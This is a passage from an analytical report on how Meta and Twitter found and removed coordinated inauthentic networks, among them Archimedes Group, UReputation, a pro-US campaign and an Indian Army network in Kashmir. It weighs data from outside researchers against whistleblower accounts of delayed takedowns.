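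DFRLab also recognized the method from a similar operation, the International Union of Virtual Media, which it had exposed in August 2018. The new Pages pointed to some of the same websites. DFRLab thought the same organization was probably responsible but could not confirm it, and Facebook did not make the connection publicly. The *META CIB & Threat Dashboard* lists the March network as a follow-on from an Iranian removal in January 2019, so Facebook may have found it by following earlier leads.

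Seven weeks later, on 16 May, Facebook banned Archimedes Group, an Israeli political marketing firm that advertised "unlimited online accounts operation" among its services. Gleicher (2019), in *Removing Coordinated Inauthentic Behavior From Israel*, reported 265 accounts, Pages, groups and events, which Facebook had again found through internal investigations. About 2.8 million accounts followed at least one Page. The operators had spent about $812,000 on ads, the first of which ran in December 2012.

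This time Facebook gave DFRLab only a subset of the network. DFRLab's *Inauthentic Israeli Facebook Assets Target the World* counted at least 13 target countries and found a good deal of material on Nigeria's elections. The operators ran a Page that supported the Nigerian candidate Atiku Abubakar and another that mocked him as Darth Vader. DFRLab guessed that they used the supportive Page to identify his supporters and later show them hostile material. It found no ideology common to the whole network and concluded that the motive was profit. A follow-up, *Archimedes Ran Politically Charged Facebook Ads in Crisis-Torn Honduras*, identified Honduras as the main target in Latin America.

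Ordinary users could see that some of the Pages were fake. A Page called "Proud to be from Niger" used a picture of a mosque in Casablanca, and a commenter pointed this out. At least two months before Facebook removed a supposed Nigerian newspaper, other users wrote in reviews that it was spreading fake news. DFRLab had fairly good evidence that the Pages belonged together. For example, Facebook's recommendation system suggested Pages about Mexico and Honduras to readers of a Page about Mozambique, although the three had no common language or subject. The public evidence tying the Pages to Archimedes was weaker, and even Facebook linked only "some" of the activity to the firm.

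### A network that outsiders found first

The Tunisian case began outside Facebook, when DFRLab (2020) started investigating Pages connected to UReputation, a communications firm in Tunisia, in September 2019. *Operation Carthage* (Carvin, 2020) describes the investigation step by step, and nearly every step used public records.

The first clue was a Facebook Page called "Fake News Checking", which launched shortly before Tunisia's presidential election and resembled a sham fact-checking Page that Archimedes had run. Its Twitter account dated from 2015 but showed no tweets from before August 2019. DFRLab searched for other people's replies to the deleted tweets and found that the account had previously belonged to a news service under another name. A co-founder of the Page listed UReputation on LinkedIn.

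DFRLab then searched for subdomains of the firm's website, which are separate sections under the same web address. One was a test server that held a near copy of the website of CERPMA, supposedly a neutral polling company. A Facebook search for CERPMA led to a Page posing as a news outlet in the Comoros. Two weeks before the country's 2019 election, the Page had published a CERPMA poll that put President Azali Assoumani sixth, with less than 11 percent. He won with more than 60 percent. When DFRLab asked the co-founder about CERPMA, he denied knowing anything about it. Later that day, the CERPMA pages on UReputation's server were no longer public.

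DFRLab took its findings to Facebook in October 2019 and asked whether the company's systems could detect coordination that public sources could not show. On 5 June 2020, Facebook announced that it had removed 446 Pages, 182 accounts, 96 groups and 209 Instagram accounts, while DFRLab had started with dozens. About 3.8 million accounts followed at least one of the Pages, and the operators had spent around $331,000 on ads.

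The network kept growing in the eight months between DFRLab's tip and Facebook's takedown. According to Facebook's data, at least 11 new Pages supporting Togo's president, Faure Gnassingbé, appeared in January 2020, three months after the tip. One of them gained nearly 30,000 followers in a month. Gnassingbé won re-election in February, and DFRLab could not tell whether the Pages had made any difference. Facebook may have had a good reason to wait, because removing the first few dozen Pages would have warned the operators before it found the several hundred others.

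UReputation was also the case in which outside researchers came closest to showing on their own who was behind a network. The test server is strong evidence against the firm, since people outside the firm could not easily have put files there. Shortly before the takedown, DFRLab found a nearly exact copy of Gnassingbé's official campaign site on another of the firm's subdomains. But the firm's relationship to a businessman whose name kept appearing in domain registrations remained "somewhat unclear" even after Facebook had shared its list.

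### The pro-US network

In July and August 2022, Twitter and Meta removed overlapping sets of accounts that promoted American interests in the Middle East and Central Asia. According to SC Media, staff at the two companies found the campaign first. Both companies then gave parts of the data to researchers at Graphika and the Stanford Internet Observatory, who published *Unheard Voice* (2022) on 24 August. They called the campaign the most extensive covert pro-Western operation that open-source researchers had yet analyzed.

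Twitter's dataset contained 299,566 tweets by 146 accounts, and Meta's contained 39 Facebook profiles, 16 Pages, two groups and 26 Instagram accounts. The researchers first separated two kinds of account that Twitter had put in the same file. Some belonged to the Trans-Regional Web Initiative, an overt US government messaging campaign that academics and journalists had already documented. The rest were covert, used invented people and sham news outlets, and appeared to belong to several campaigns over almost five years. One account from the Afghanistan campaign had been tweeting since October 2017.

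The researchers also found the operators on five other platforms. The sham outlets aimed at Central Asia had accounts on YouTube, Telegram and the Russian networks VKontakte and Odnoklassniki. YouTube had suspended most of the accounts on its platform, but those on the other three were still active when the report came out. Neither Twitter nor Meta could have removed them, and a reader who saw only the two companies' announcements would have thought the operation was over.

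The posting times were good evidence of automation. Accounts in three of the four regional groups posted almost exclusively in the first second of a minute, and two groups posted at intervals of roughly 15 or 30 minutes. Several Facebook Pages quickly gained up to several thousand followers and then lost some in mid-2021, possibly because the operators had bought fake followers that Facebook later deleted. Few people noticed the posts, and the average tweet received 0.49 likes.

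The researchers could not say who ran the covert accounts. Twitter gave the "presumptive countries of origin" as the US and Great Britain, while Meta named only the US. Neither identified an organization or shared its technical evidence. Public evidence was limited. One account that posed as a person in Iraq had previously claimed to work on behalf of the US military, and some content had appeared on both the overt and the covert accounts. Facebook publicly listed the administrators of four Pages as located in France, which the researchers noted but could not explain. DiResta now describes the operators as contractors linked to the Pentagon, but the researchers did not make that claim in their 2022 report.

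### How long the networks had run

The table gives the earliest known activity for the four networks with a usable date.

| Network | First lead | Earliest known activity | Removed | Time before removal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pakistan Army pages | Facebook | Accounts from 2010 and 2011 | April 2019 | Over seven years |
| Archimedes Group | Facebook | First ad, December 2012 | May 2019 | Up to six and a half years |
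| UReputation | DFRLab | Pages from 2016 | June 2020 | About four years |
| Pro-US network | Twitter and Facebook | Tweets from October 2017 | July and August 2022 | Almost five years |

These are upper limits on how long the deception lasted, because an operator can start a Page honestly, or buy one, and use it covertly later. Dates of first ads are especially unreliable. Facebook reported that an Indian network it linked to people at an IT firm, Silver Touch, had one Page and ran its first ad in June 2014. But DFRLab's *#ElectionWatch* found that the Page, "The India Eye", was not created until 2016, so the first ad must have promoted something else.

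Even with that allowance, the cases fit poorly with the companies' argument that they usually remove a network before it builds an audience. Three of the four networks had between 2.8 and 3.8 million Facebook followers. Meta could fairly answer that those three cases date from the first two years after it adopted its rule on coordinated inauthentic behavior in 2018. A company that has just started looking will find networks that have accumulated over a decade, and the ones it finds later should be younger. The selection of cases also favors old networks, because an operation that runs for seven years has more chances to be caught than one that lasts seven weeks, and it leaves more for researchers to write about.

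The pro-US network is harder to explain this way. One covert account began tweeting in October 2017, but most of the Afghanistan group became active only in 2019, and the operators created the Central Asia accounts between June 2020 and March 2022. By then Facebook and Twitter were announcing takedowns regularly, yet the oldest Central Asia accounts lasted about two years. Graphika and the Observatory observed that researchers had overwhelmingly studied authoritarian governments, chiefly Russia, China and Iran. The platforms' investigators may have had the same focus, which could explain why the accounts lasted that long.

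### Who had the first lead

Colliver, King and Maharasingam-Shah (2020) wrote *Hoodwinked* for the Institute for Strategic Dialogue, a London think tank. They read Facebook's reports on the 78 networks it removed between July 2018 and July 2020 and counted how the company said it had found them. Facebook named more than one source for some networks, so the counts by source add up to more than 78.

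| How Facebook explained the find | Networks |
|---|---|
| Internal team | 24 |
| Internal team, during election monitoring | 10 |
| Ongoing investigation, or links to earlier removals | 25 |
| News or other public reporting | 12 |
| Tip from researchers, civil society, journalists or a security firm | 12 |
| Tip from another platform | 3 |
| Tip from law enforcement | 2 |
| Not specified | 3 |

Outside sources therefore had a part in 29 removals, or 37 percent, if no network received two kinds of outside help. The table's three internal categories cover at most 59 networks, and Facebook gave no explanation for three, so at least 16 of the 78 came to its attention entirely from outside. Most leads were internal, but outsiders contributed more than occasionally.

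The count probably understates outside researchers' role, since it relies on Facebook's explanations and credits only the latest lead. *Network analysis and attribution* describes how the security firm FireEye exposed a large Iranian operation in August 2018 by connecting apparently unrelated websites through details in their registration records, such as email addresses. When Facebook later removed Iranian accounts because of links to earlier removals, the lead would count as internal even if FireEye's work had prompted those earlier removals. FireEye gave Facebook a new tip about another Iranian network in May 2019, and Facebook then shared some of the accounts with DFRLab.

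There is similar doubt about how Facebook found "The India Eye." Facebook said it found the page through internal investigation, but AltNews, an Indian fact-checking outlet, had reported the year before that a related website was running on Silver Touch's servers. Several other regional outlets had reported that the page was spreading false claims. Its engagement kept rising, and it had over 2 million followers when Facebook removed it. Facebook's investigators may well have found the page on their own, but outsiders can't tell.

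CJR's *Facebook and the dilemma of coordinated inauthentic behavior* notes that journalists often complain that Facebook acts only after press coverage. Public reporting played a part in only 12 of the 78 removals, which doesn't support the complaint as a general description. But that count leaves out the networks Facebook didn't remove, which are partly what the complaint is about.

Even a small outside lead can help a platform find a coordinated network. Meta found three of the four coordinated networks it removed in November 2021 through internal investigation. It began investigating the fourth, a Chinese network, after reading public reports about a single fake account. It removed 595 Facebook accounts, 86 Instagram accounts, 21 Pages and four groups, and linked the network to employees of a Chinese information security firm, among others. As with UReputation, outsiders provided the initial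 lead, and the company used its private records to determine the network's size.

### Did the researchers see only what they were given?

Researchers who depended on the platforms for data could study only what the platforms chose to share. DFRLab received a subset of the Archimedes network, and the Observatory received a portion of the Mind Force network. Twitter added 24 accounts and 103,385 tweets to the pro-US dataset on 23 August 2022, one day before the report on it came out. This increased the number of tweets by about a third, too late for the researchers to include them.

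The companies' choice of which networks to share was a bigger problem than missing accounts. A partner that receives a list of removed accounts can test whether they look fake and whether the company's description fits, but it cannot learn which networks the company found and left alone, or never looked for. Colliver and colleagues warned that Facebook's takedowns might reflect "finding what you look for", because the company's attention depends on its staff's languages and on pressure from politicians and the press. A partner's report on a Russian network could be accurate even if the company was ignoring a similar one in Honduras.

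Colliver and colleagues found that Facebook gave data, live or historical, to only a handful of partners, so other researchers could not check the partners' conclusions. Investigators whom the Carnegie Endowment (2022) consulted complained that platform data was scarce and worried that US and European reforms might neglect researchers in other regions. They also said that too many studies covered only one platform or one country. This weakens the claim that outsiders can follow activity across platforms, because many of them evidently lacked the data or money to do so.

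The objection is weakest where researchers went beyond the account lists platforms gave them. For DFRLab's *Operation Secondary Infektion* (2019), Facebook supplied some account names shortly before a takedown in May 2019. The researchers started from those names, but all their findings about other platforms came from their own work. In the UReputation case, they had identified the firm before Facebook gave them anything.

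Outsiders can also find networks without any list. *Uncovering Coordinated Cross-Platform Information Operations* (2024) began with X accounts discussing the US presidential election. The researchers linked accounts that behaved similarly and kept the top 1 percent by eigenvector centrality, a score that is high for accounts strongly connected to other well-connected accounts. Among them was a group with nearly identical profile pictures and biographies that promoted the Republican candidate and sent readers to the same websites. The operation extended to YouTube. The researchers identified the websites only after the method had picked out the accounts, so the shared links were a partly independent check on the method. Such evidence is useful for showing that accounts belong together, but it rarely identifies who is paying for them.

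Neither the platforms nor outside researchers have given the public much useful evidence about mistaken removals. After the UReputation takedown, the co-manager of Radyoon, a Tunisian web radio station, told the free-expression group ARTICLE 19 that Facebook had deleted the station's page and those of many Tunisian musicians and artists, and that they had no connection with the firm (*Tunisia*). DFRLab had noticed that some of the accounts Facebook gave it looked like ordinary marketing for musicians, restaurants and doctors. These might have been clients of the firm, covers for its political work, or unrelated accounts that Facebook removed by mistake. Facebook's records of who managed the pages could probably have settled the question, but DFRLab did not have them.

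## The whistleblowers' case that publicity decides what is removed

Outside researchers could not learn which networks a company had found and left in place, but some employees knew, and a few have spoken publicly. The best known are Sophie Zhang and Frances Haugen, who worked at Facebook, and Peiter Zatko, Twitter's former head of security. Zhang makes the boldest claim. In *Facebook whistleblower*, an Associated Press interview (Ortutay, 2021), she said she thought that whether Facebook acted on a case was "entirely a function of how much I yelled". On this view, the investigators are competent, but their findings lead to a takedown only when someone makes inaction embarrassing.

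Some of the evidence consists of internal documents or the companies' own announcements. Some of it is one person's memory.

### Zhang's work at Facebook

Zhang joined Facebook in January 2018 as a data scientist on the team that dealt with fake engagement, most of which is commercial. In her spare time, and with her managers' knowledge, she also looked for fake engagement that benefited politicians, which she described to a UK parliamentary committee in October 2021 as "moonlighting" (rough transcript in Hendrix 2021, *Facebook whistleblower Sophie Zhang testifies to UK Parliament*). Facebook fired her in September 2020 for poor performance, and she accepts that she was underperforming in the job it had hired her to do. On her last day she posted a long memo on an internal forum, and BuzzFeed News reported on it on 14 September (Popovich 2020, *Whistleblower Alleges Facebook Failed to Act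 on Worldwide Political Manipulation*).

Zhang's unofficial role matters for weighing her evidence. She saw cases that had not been assigned to anyone, but other teams may have been slow to respond partly because reporting those cases was not her job.

Zhang's explanation is that it mattered who was complaining. If Facebook ignores a network reported by an opposition party or a charity, that group can go to the New York Times, but an employee normally can't. Zhang tried to get the same leverage by arguing to colleagues that outsiders were bound to notice such obvious activity eventually, and that Facebook would look terrible if it had known for a year. According to The Week's *Former Facebook data scientist details how company 'ignored' manipulation*, she wrote in her memo that the company tended to focus on activity that posed public relations risks rather than on electoral or civic harm.

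The Associated Press noted that Facebook had not disputed the facts of Zhang's story. But the company said it fundamentally disagreed with her "characterization of our priorities" and pointed to the more than 150 networks it had taken down, about half of them domestic. Zhang compared this to a spouse who is asked whether they did the dishes yesterday and answers that they always prioritize the dishes.

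### Pages that posed as people

Zhang's two largest cases depended on a gap in Facebook's rules. Facebook limited how many profiles one person could run but set no comparable limit on Pages, as Global Voices' *How Azerbaijan's government abused Facebook's loopholes* (2021) explained. A Page is supposed to represent a business, an organization or a public figure. But an operator could give a Page an ordinary person's name and a stock photo, then use it to comment under news articles, where most readers would take it for a person. A single government employee with one genuine account could therefore comment as dozens of apparent citizens.

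Operators used this method heavily, according to Facebook's own figures. The network Facebook removed in Honduras had 1,488 Pages and 181 accounts, about eight Pages per account. The one in Azerbaijan had 7,665 Pages and 589 Facebook accounts, about 13 Pages per account. Facebook's estimate of the share of fake accounts would have missed most of this activity because it counts accounts, not Pages.

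Meta says its current policy bans deception with inauthentic "Accounts, Pages, Groups, etc.", so as written it covers the Pages too. The twelve networks in Meta's August 2026 report had only 163 Pages in total. Operators may have stopped using Pages this way, or Meta may not be finding the networks that still do.

### Honduras

About six months after she joined, Zhang noticed that most of the likes on posts by the president of Honduras were fake. Many came from Pages made to look like users. She concluded that one of the president's employees was running the operation quite openly. She told her manager, the threat intelligence team and several other teams, and she briefed Guy Rosen, Facebook's vice president of integrity. By her account, nearly everyone agreed that the situation was terrible, but they disagreed about whose job it was and how much priority it deserved. Facebook took nine months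 to start an investigation and eleven and a half to remove the network.

Facebook's announcement, *Removing Coordinated Inauthentic Behavior in Thailand, Russia, Ukraine and Honduras* (Gleicher, 2019), supports much of this. It linked some of the activity to people who managed social media for the Honduran government. About 120,000 accounts followed the Pages, and the operators had spent more than $23,000 on ads. The announcement came out in July 2019, and eleven and a half months earlier was August 2018, which fits Zhang's account of when she found the network. But only Zhang has described the delay. The announcement credits an internal investigation and does not mention when Facebook first heard of the problem.

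The same announcement covered three other networks, and Facebook credited outside help in each case: civil society groups in Thailand, public reporting that included a Ukrainian fact-checking organization, and law enforcement in Ukraine. Facebook credited no outside help in the Honduras case, which is consistent with Zhang's argument that cases without an outside complainant waited longer. The evidence would be stronger if Facebook had disclosed how long the other three cases took.

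The committee's chair asked Zhang whether Facebook had held back because the fake accounts increased activity on the platform. She doubted that anyone had thought of it, since a few thousand fakes were a tiny part of the total. She guessed that the delay came mainly from the time a takedown requires, and perhaps partly from political caution about acting against a president. She also said the network came back immediately after Facebook removed it.

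### Azerbaijan

Zhang gives her most precise dates for the Azerbaijani case, in slides for California legislators. In the table below, the report on her memo comes from Popovich, and everything else comes from Zhang's *Briefing to California Senate Judiciary Committee*.

| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| August 2019 | Zhang reports the network. The Eastern Europe and Middle East teams both say it is not theirs. |
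| November 2019 | After arrests of protesters in Azerbaijan, she raises it again. |
| February 2020 | An investigator confirms her findings and the involvement of the ruling party. |
| April 2020 | Azerbaijan furloughs non-essential workers because of COVID-19, and the commenting temporarily stops. Zhang presents this as further evidence. |
| August 2020 | After mass arrests of opposition leaders, she raises it again, and Facebook opens a formal investigation. |
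| 4 September 2020 | Facebook fires Zhang. |
| 14 September 2020 | BuzzFeed News reports on her memo. |
| 8 October 2020 | Facebook removes the network. |

The process took 14 months, including eight after an investigator had confirmed the ruling party's involvement. Zhang estimated that the network posted about a million comments a month to harass the opposition. Its staff started at 9 a.m. Baku time, stopped for lunch at 1 p.m. and took weekends and public holidays off. They coordinated in Facebook messaging groups with names such as "1st day shift".

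Facebook's announcement matches Zhang's account on the main points. *Removing Coordinated Inauthentic Behavior* (Gleicher, 2020) reports that the comments appeared in what looked like regular weekday shifts, and links the network to the youth union of the ruling New Azerbaijani Party. Facebook said it had found the network through an internal investigation into suspected fake engagement in the region. That describes Zhang's work fairly well, although the announcement does not mention her.

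Facebook also reported that most of the engagement with these comments seemed to come from the network's own Pages, so the operation probably wasn't very effective as propaganda. But Zhang's complaint was about harassment, and hundreds of hostile comments may intimidate a dissident even if nobody else engages with them.

It is hard to say how much publicity contributed to the removal. Zhang's slides leave out the BuzzFeed story, which appeared 24 days before the takedown. The story can't have prompted the formal investigation, because by Zhang's account Facebook had opened it the month before. The story may well have sped up the takedown, but an ordinary investigation could also have taken those weeks to map more than 7,000 Pages.

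Zhang says that Facebook then failed to stop the operators from returning, and that they went on to harass outlets including the BBC's Azerbaijani service.

### A network linked to an Indian member of parliament

The Caravan's *How Facebook delayed action on inauthentic accounts benefitting BJP MP Vinod Sonkar* (2022) drew on redacted internal messages that Zhang had shared with a group of Indian news organizations. In early December 2019 she reported three networks of suspicious accounts. One had 526 accounts and promoted politicians of the opposition Congress party in Punjab. Another had 51 accounts and promoted other Congress politicians, and the third had 65 and promoted politicians of the governing Bharatiya Janata Party (BJP). About a week later she reported a fourth, with around 50 accounts, that boosted posts by Vinod Kumar Sonkar, a BJP member of parliament.

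A second investigator confirmed all four networks. On 19 December a manager locked the accounts in the first three until their users proved their identity, but overlooked the fourth. When Zhang pointed this out, the manager asked whether everyone was comfortable acting against it. One of its accounts was Sonkar's own. Facebook's "cross-check" system, which gave prominent users an extra layer of review, listed his account as "Government partner" and "High Priority Indian". Zhang suggested leaving Sonkar's account alone and locking the others, but there is no record of any action in the thread.

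Zhang asked for action five times, and her colleagues gave several reasons for not taking it. The threat intelligence team was busy with high-risk situations surrounding India's citizenship law. The second investigator noted that the accounts did not seem to post deceptive content, but later agreed with Zhang that they were inauthentic and should be locked. A threat intelligence investigator then wrote that there seemed to be no politically motivated coordinated inauthentic behavior, so the task could be closed.

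Facebook moved much faster on a comparable case in February 2020. The Congress network in Punjab had returned with new accounts, which an investigator linked to people who ran the Pages of three Congress politicians. Shivnath Thukral, a senior policy executive in India, approved action within about eight hours. The politicians and the people who ran their Pages denied involvement with inauthentic networks.

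Zhang believes that Facebook was more hesitant with the BJP than with other parties. The messages partly support this, but Facebook had also acted against the 65 accounts that promoted BJP politicians. Reluctance to act against a sitting member's own account explains the record about as well as a preference for his party.

Facebook's changing replies do not help its case. It first told the Guardian that it had put the vast majority of the Sonkar accounts through an identity check in December 2019 and early 2020. When the newspaper pointed out that the documents showed no such action, the company said it had removed part of the cluster in May 2020 and was monitoring the rest. It later said that a specialist team had reviewed the accounts and that the few not meeting the criteria for removal were inactive. Meta told The Caravan that it had not received the documents and that no one person decides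 such cases. Sonkar did not respond to the magazine's questions.

Zhang's account of a video call on 8 January 2020 is the most direct support for the claim about publicity, but also the least documented. She says her manager's boss told her on the call to stop working on political networks. She recalls him saying roughly that if the harm were important enough, it would cause enough bad press for the company to notice and assign more people. She has no record of the call, so her memory is the only evidence for the remark about bad press. The order itself is credible because she has screenshots of a later conversation in which she objected to it to a more senior manager.

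### The Indian Army's network in Kashmir

The evidence about Kashmir is independent of Zhang. Joseph Menn and Gerry Shih reported the case in the Washington Post in September 2023, in an article collected in the Pulitzer Prizes' *Finalist*. One employee who had worked on the case described it to them, and three others confirmed the internal dispute. Facebook did not contest the account.

Around late 2020, Facebook's investigators in the United States found hundreds of fake accounts whose operators posed as residents of Kashmir. The accounts praised the Indian Army and accused Kashmiri journalists of sedition. They posted in bursts with similar wording, some had technical details in common, and location data linked some to an Indian Army building. The investigators concluded that the Chinar Corps, the army's main force in Kashmir, was running them. After the investigators had spent a couple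 of months mapping the network, Nathaniel Gleicher, the head of security policy, informed the company's Delhi office.

Facebook executives in India objected, warning against antagonizing a government over its actions in territory it controls. They wanted to consult local lawyers and feared they could be imprisoned for treason. Their fear grew after Indian police visited Twitter's offices in 2021, during a dispute over tweets by protesting farmers. Two former Facebook executives considered the fear genuine, although the authorities never took legal action against the staff.

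While Facebook was deadlocked, its investigators passed their findings to Twitter, where the army ran a parallel network. They hoped Twitter would act first, so that Facebook would not have to face the government alone. Twitter did nothing and cited technical problems, but former employees told the Post that it was avoiding a confrontation because it needed growth in India and feared for its staff there.

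The dispute lasted about a year, until the US team demanded a decision from Nick Clegg, then Meta's vice president of global affairs. Clegg sided with the investigators, and Facebook removed the network on 28 January 2022. But the executives in India asked Meta not to announce the removal, and Clegg and the chief legal officer agreed. They had the policy changed so that Meta would disclose takedowns unless doing so would endanger employees. Meta's next quarterly threat report included networks aimed at seven countries, among them Iran, Ukraine and Brazil, but did not mention India.

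Meta also suspended the Chinar Corps's official accounts, which had been working with the fake ones. According to The Wire, an Indian news site, Meta restored them after 12 days. On consecutive days, the Indian Express published conflicting explanations from official sources. In one, the sources blamed Pakistani users for mass-reporting the army's accounts. Meta made no announcement, so readers could not tell which explanation was right.

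Twitter removed its part of the network that March and shared the data with researchers. In September 2022, the Stanford Internet Observatory published an analysis of 1,198 accounts. Many had bios about loving India and pictures taken from elsewhere online. Two of them, @KashmirTraitors and @KashmirTraitor1, mainly attacked journalists, activists and politicians. The official Chinar Corps account was the seventh most mentioned or retweeted in the network. The Observatory found the content consistent with the Chinar Corps's objectives but did not attribute the network to the army because it had no technical evidence. Facebook's investigators had that evidence a year and a half earlier, and the public learned of it only because employees spoke to reporters.

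The possible consequences were also more serious than in most published cases. The accounts attacked Qazi Shibli, the editor of the Kashmiriyat, who said he lost staff and sources because of the pressure. Their most popular tweet targeted Fahad Shah, the founder of the Kashmir Walla magazine. The authorities later arrested Shah, and he was still in prison in September 2023. Nobody has shown that the tweets led to his arrest. Shelby Grossman, one of the Stanford researchers, told The Wire that it was very hard to determine what effect the network had on its targets.

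The Kashmir case only partly supports the claim that publicity decides what is removed. No news story forced Facebook to act, and it removed the network after employees appealed to a senior executive. If anything, the prospect of publicity delayed the removal, because the Delhi office feared how the government would respond. The case gives much stronger support to a broader complaint, that investigators could prove a violation and still lose the argument for reasons unrelated to the evidence.

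Fear of political trouble may also have affected which cases Facebook looked for. Brian Fishman, who led the company's work against extremist groups until 2021, told the Post that investigators with limited time might avoid countries where they expected such trouble and look somewhere like Azerbaijan instead. He called this a chilling effect. If he is right, the number of networks Meta has attributed to each country partly reflects which governments it was willing to upset.

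### Haugen's papers and the troll-farm Pages

Frances Haugen's documents, which many news organizations reported on in 2021, cover far more than fake accounts, but one comparison in them is directly relevant to the companies' statistics. According to The Philadelphia Inquirer (2021), Mark Zuckerberg, Facebook's chief executive, had testified that the company removed 94 percent of the hate speech it found, while its researchers estimated internally that it was removing less than 5 percent of all hate speech on the platform. Both figures could be accurate, because the first leaves out everything Facebook failed to find. Dani Lever, a Facebook spokeswoman, said the findings were based on selected documents without any context.

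Hate speech is one of the few cases in which outsiders can compare a platform's public success rate with its private estimate of the total amount. The gap was very large, which is a further reason for caution about Meta's 99.9 percent figure for fake accounts, although coordinated networks may be easier or harder to find than hate speech.

In another leaked report, Jeff Allen, then a Facebook employee, found that troll farms based in Eastern Europe were running large sets of Pages before the 2020 US election, aimed mainly at Christian, Black and Native American users. Together the Pages reached 140 million Americans a month, according to Salon's *Facebook allowed trolls to reach 140 million Americans a month* (2021), which relied on a copy of the report obtained by MIT Technology Review. One troll farm's Page was the largest Christian American Page on Facebook. Allen wrote that Facebook had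 not fundamentally changed its platform "to make it resilient against these actors".

The 140 million figure is the number of people who saw at least one of the Pages' posts in a month. About three quarters of them followed none of the Pages; Facebook's recommendation system had put the posts in their feeds. The operators mostly copied posts that had already done well elsewhere. This suggests they wanted advertising money more than votes, since someone with a political message would be less likely to post whatever was popular. The figure is good evidence that fake or deceptive Pages could reach a huge audience, but not that 140 million people saw propaganda.

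*How Deceptive Online Networks Reached Millions in the US 2020 Elections*, a later study from NYU's Center for Social Media and Politics, gives a much lower figure. It found that 49 deceptive networks reached at least 36.79 million adult Americans on Facebook, or 14.63 percent of active adult users, and 2.98 million on Instagram. The two estimates are compatible because they cover different networks and count reach differently.

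### Inside Twitter

Peiter Zatko, who left Twitter in January 2022, disclosed internal documents that August. His claims about how the company counted bots got the most attention, but a report by the consultancy Alethea Group is more relevant to coordinated networks. Alethea prepared it for Twitter from internal information and staff interviews. Just Security's *Whistleblower Documents Show Problems in Twitter's Handling of 'Election Integrity'* (2022) summarized a redacted copy.

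For the 2020 US election, Twitter relied on about 100 full-time staff across its site integrity and safety teams, plus volunteers from elsewhere in the company. Employees described burnout, and the work took up so many people that Twitter postponed the launch of Fleets, a new product. Coverage was much thinner abroad. Twitter had designated Japan's July 2022 election a priority, but the consultants found that it could not provide even a scaled-back version of its American effort. The site integrity team had no Japanese speakers, and Twitter had only one trust and safety employee in Tokyo. Staff in Brazil had asked for more help during that country's 2020 elections but did not get it.

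Analysts also depended on outdated, manual tools and often wrote their own code. Even for a small update, they had to ask other teams for an engineer, and those teams could put them on a waiting list. One consultant needed five separate tools to label a single tweet.

The consultants' assessment is the best evidence on staffing in this section, because Twitter commissioned it and had no obvious reason to want a harsh verdict. It is less direct evidence about fake networks, because it covered Twitter's handling of misinformation and disinformation in general, including content tasks such as labeling tweets. But a team with no Japanese speakers would also have trouble judging whether a cluster of Japanese accounts was fake.

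The report shows that Twitter often made policy in response to American events, such as the 2020 election and a manipulated video of Nancy Pelosi, which is similar to what Zhang described at Facebook. But it does not show that publicity decided what Twitter removed.

### How much publicity explains

Zhang told Parliament that most of Facebook's investigations began with outside reports. The company's announcements don't quite support this. Investigations of five of the ten networks Gleicher described in October 2020 began with leads from the Washington Post, local media in Myanmar, Twitter, the FBI, and civil society groups and the news site Rappler in the Philippines. Together with the 78 earlier removals that the Institute for Strategic Dialogue examined, that makes 34 of 88, or 39 percent, with some outside involvement. But Zhang was mostly describing reports that led to no action, which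 the announcements leave out.

Facebook could also be slow to act on outside tips. It took eight months to remove the UReputation network after DFRLab reported it. That was faster than in Honduras or Azerbaijan, but not by enough to support the claim that outside attention matters most.

Publicity seemed to affect what investigators worked on. During Britain's 2019 election, Facebook users posted suspiciously uniform messages of support for Boris Johnson. Journalists and politicians suspected bots, and Zhang received about six urgent requests to investigate. She found that the posts came from real Britons who thought it was funny to imitate bots. In early 2020, American news coverage of a supposedly Russian Page prompted another urgent investigation, which traced it to a man in North Carolina who was pretending to be Russian. Zhang says that Facebook was slower to act on actual Russian bots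 active in US politics at the same time, though she adds that they had no government link and no significant effect.

The companies' best defense is that investigators are scarce, so they have to rank the cases. Facebook employees told Zhang that even a very rich company cannot quickly expand a trained team. She believed this for a while, but later decided that a company that took the problem seriously would have worked harder to keep its experienced staff. She also told Parliament that the takedown teams were chronically under-resourced, which she considered a choice about priorities.

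The defense is reasonably convincing for the Sonkar network. Fifty accounts promoting one politician were a minor matter, and the threat intelligence team sensibly put unrest over the citizenship law first. The defense is less convincing for Azerbaijan, where two teams each said the case belonged to someone else and Facebook waited months to act after confirming who was responsible. It fails for Kashmir because the investigators had already finished their work.

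Zhang also pointed to a bad incentive in how Facebook ranked cases. Fake accounts with an obvious link to a politician were often harder to remove than those without a clear one, because removing them required approval from staff who also managed relations with governments. Officials could therefore be safer if they made little effort to hide their involvement. Honduras, the Sonkar case and Kashmir all fit this pattern.

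The whistleblowers' case as a whole warrants caution because it rests on a handful of people from two companies, and nearly all the events took place before 2022. Employees also rarely leak stories about cases that went smoothly. Facebook said in 2021 that it had taken down more than 150 networks, and the whistleblowers have described long delays in only a few. Meta has since published some cases that were awkward for governments, including the pro-government network in Pakistan that it reported in March 2026.

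A more recent outside investigation suggests that the problem in India had not gone away. In September 2024, *NewsGuard Uncovers Massive India-Aligned Network Using AI and Fake Accounts* (Dimitriadis, 2024) described at least 1,409 fake accounts on Facebook and X that praised the Indian Army and attacked Pakistan. Once, 456 Facebook accounts published identical posts, and the network kept this up for three years. After NewsGuard, a company that rates the reliability of news sources, asked about the accounts, Meta said that it had taken action against a cluster of accounts and Pages. X sent an automated reply.

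NewsGuard saw signs of a link to the Indian Army but could not establish who ran the network, and Meta's statement to NewsGuard did not name an operator. The accounts had been active since September 2021, four months before Facebook removed the Chinar Corps network. If the same people ran both networks, part of the operation survived a takedown that had taken a year to approve.

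## The sceptics' case on small effects and censorship

Some sceptics argue that most coordinated networks persuade almost nobody, so a platform that misses a few has done little harm. If they are right, the delays that the whistleblowers described matter less. Others argue that the search for fake accounts gave governments a way to silence lawful speech. The two views are independent and rest on different evidence.

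### Russian accounts and the 2016 vote

*Exposure to the Russian Internet Research Agency foreign influence campaign on Twitter* (Eady, Paskhalis and colleagues, 2023) provides the best evidence on persuasion. The polling firm YouGov surveyed 1,496 American Twitter users in April 2016 and again just before the November election, and asked them afterwards how they had voted. The researchers collected about 1.2 billion posts from the accounts these people followed and looked for posts by accounts that Twitter later identified as foreign operations. They then tested whether people with more Russian posts in their feeds changed their views or votes differently from the rest. Twitter was barely policing such networks in 2016, so the study comes close to showing what happens when policing fails.

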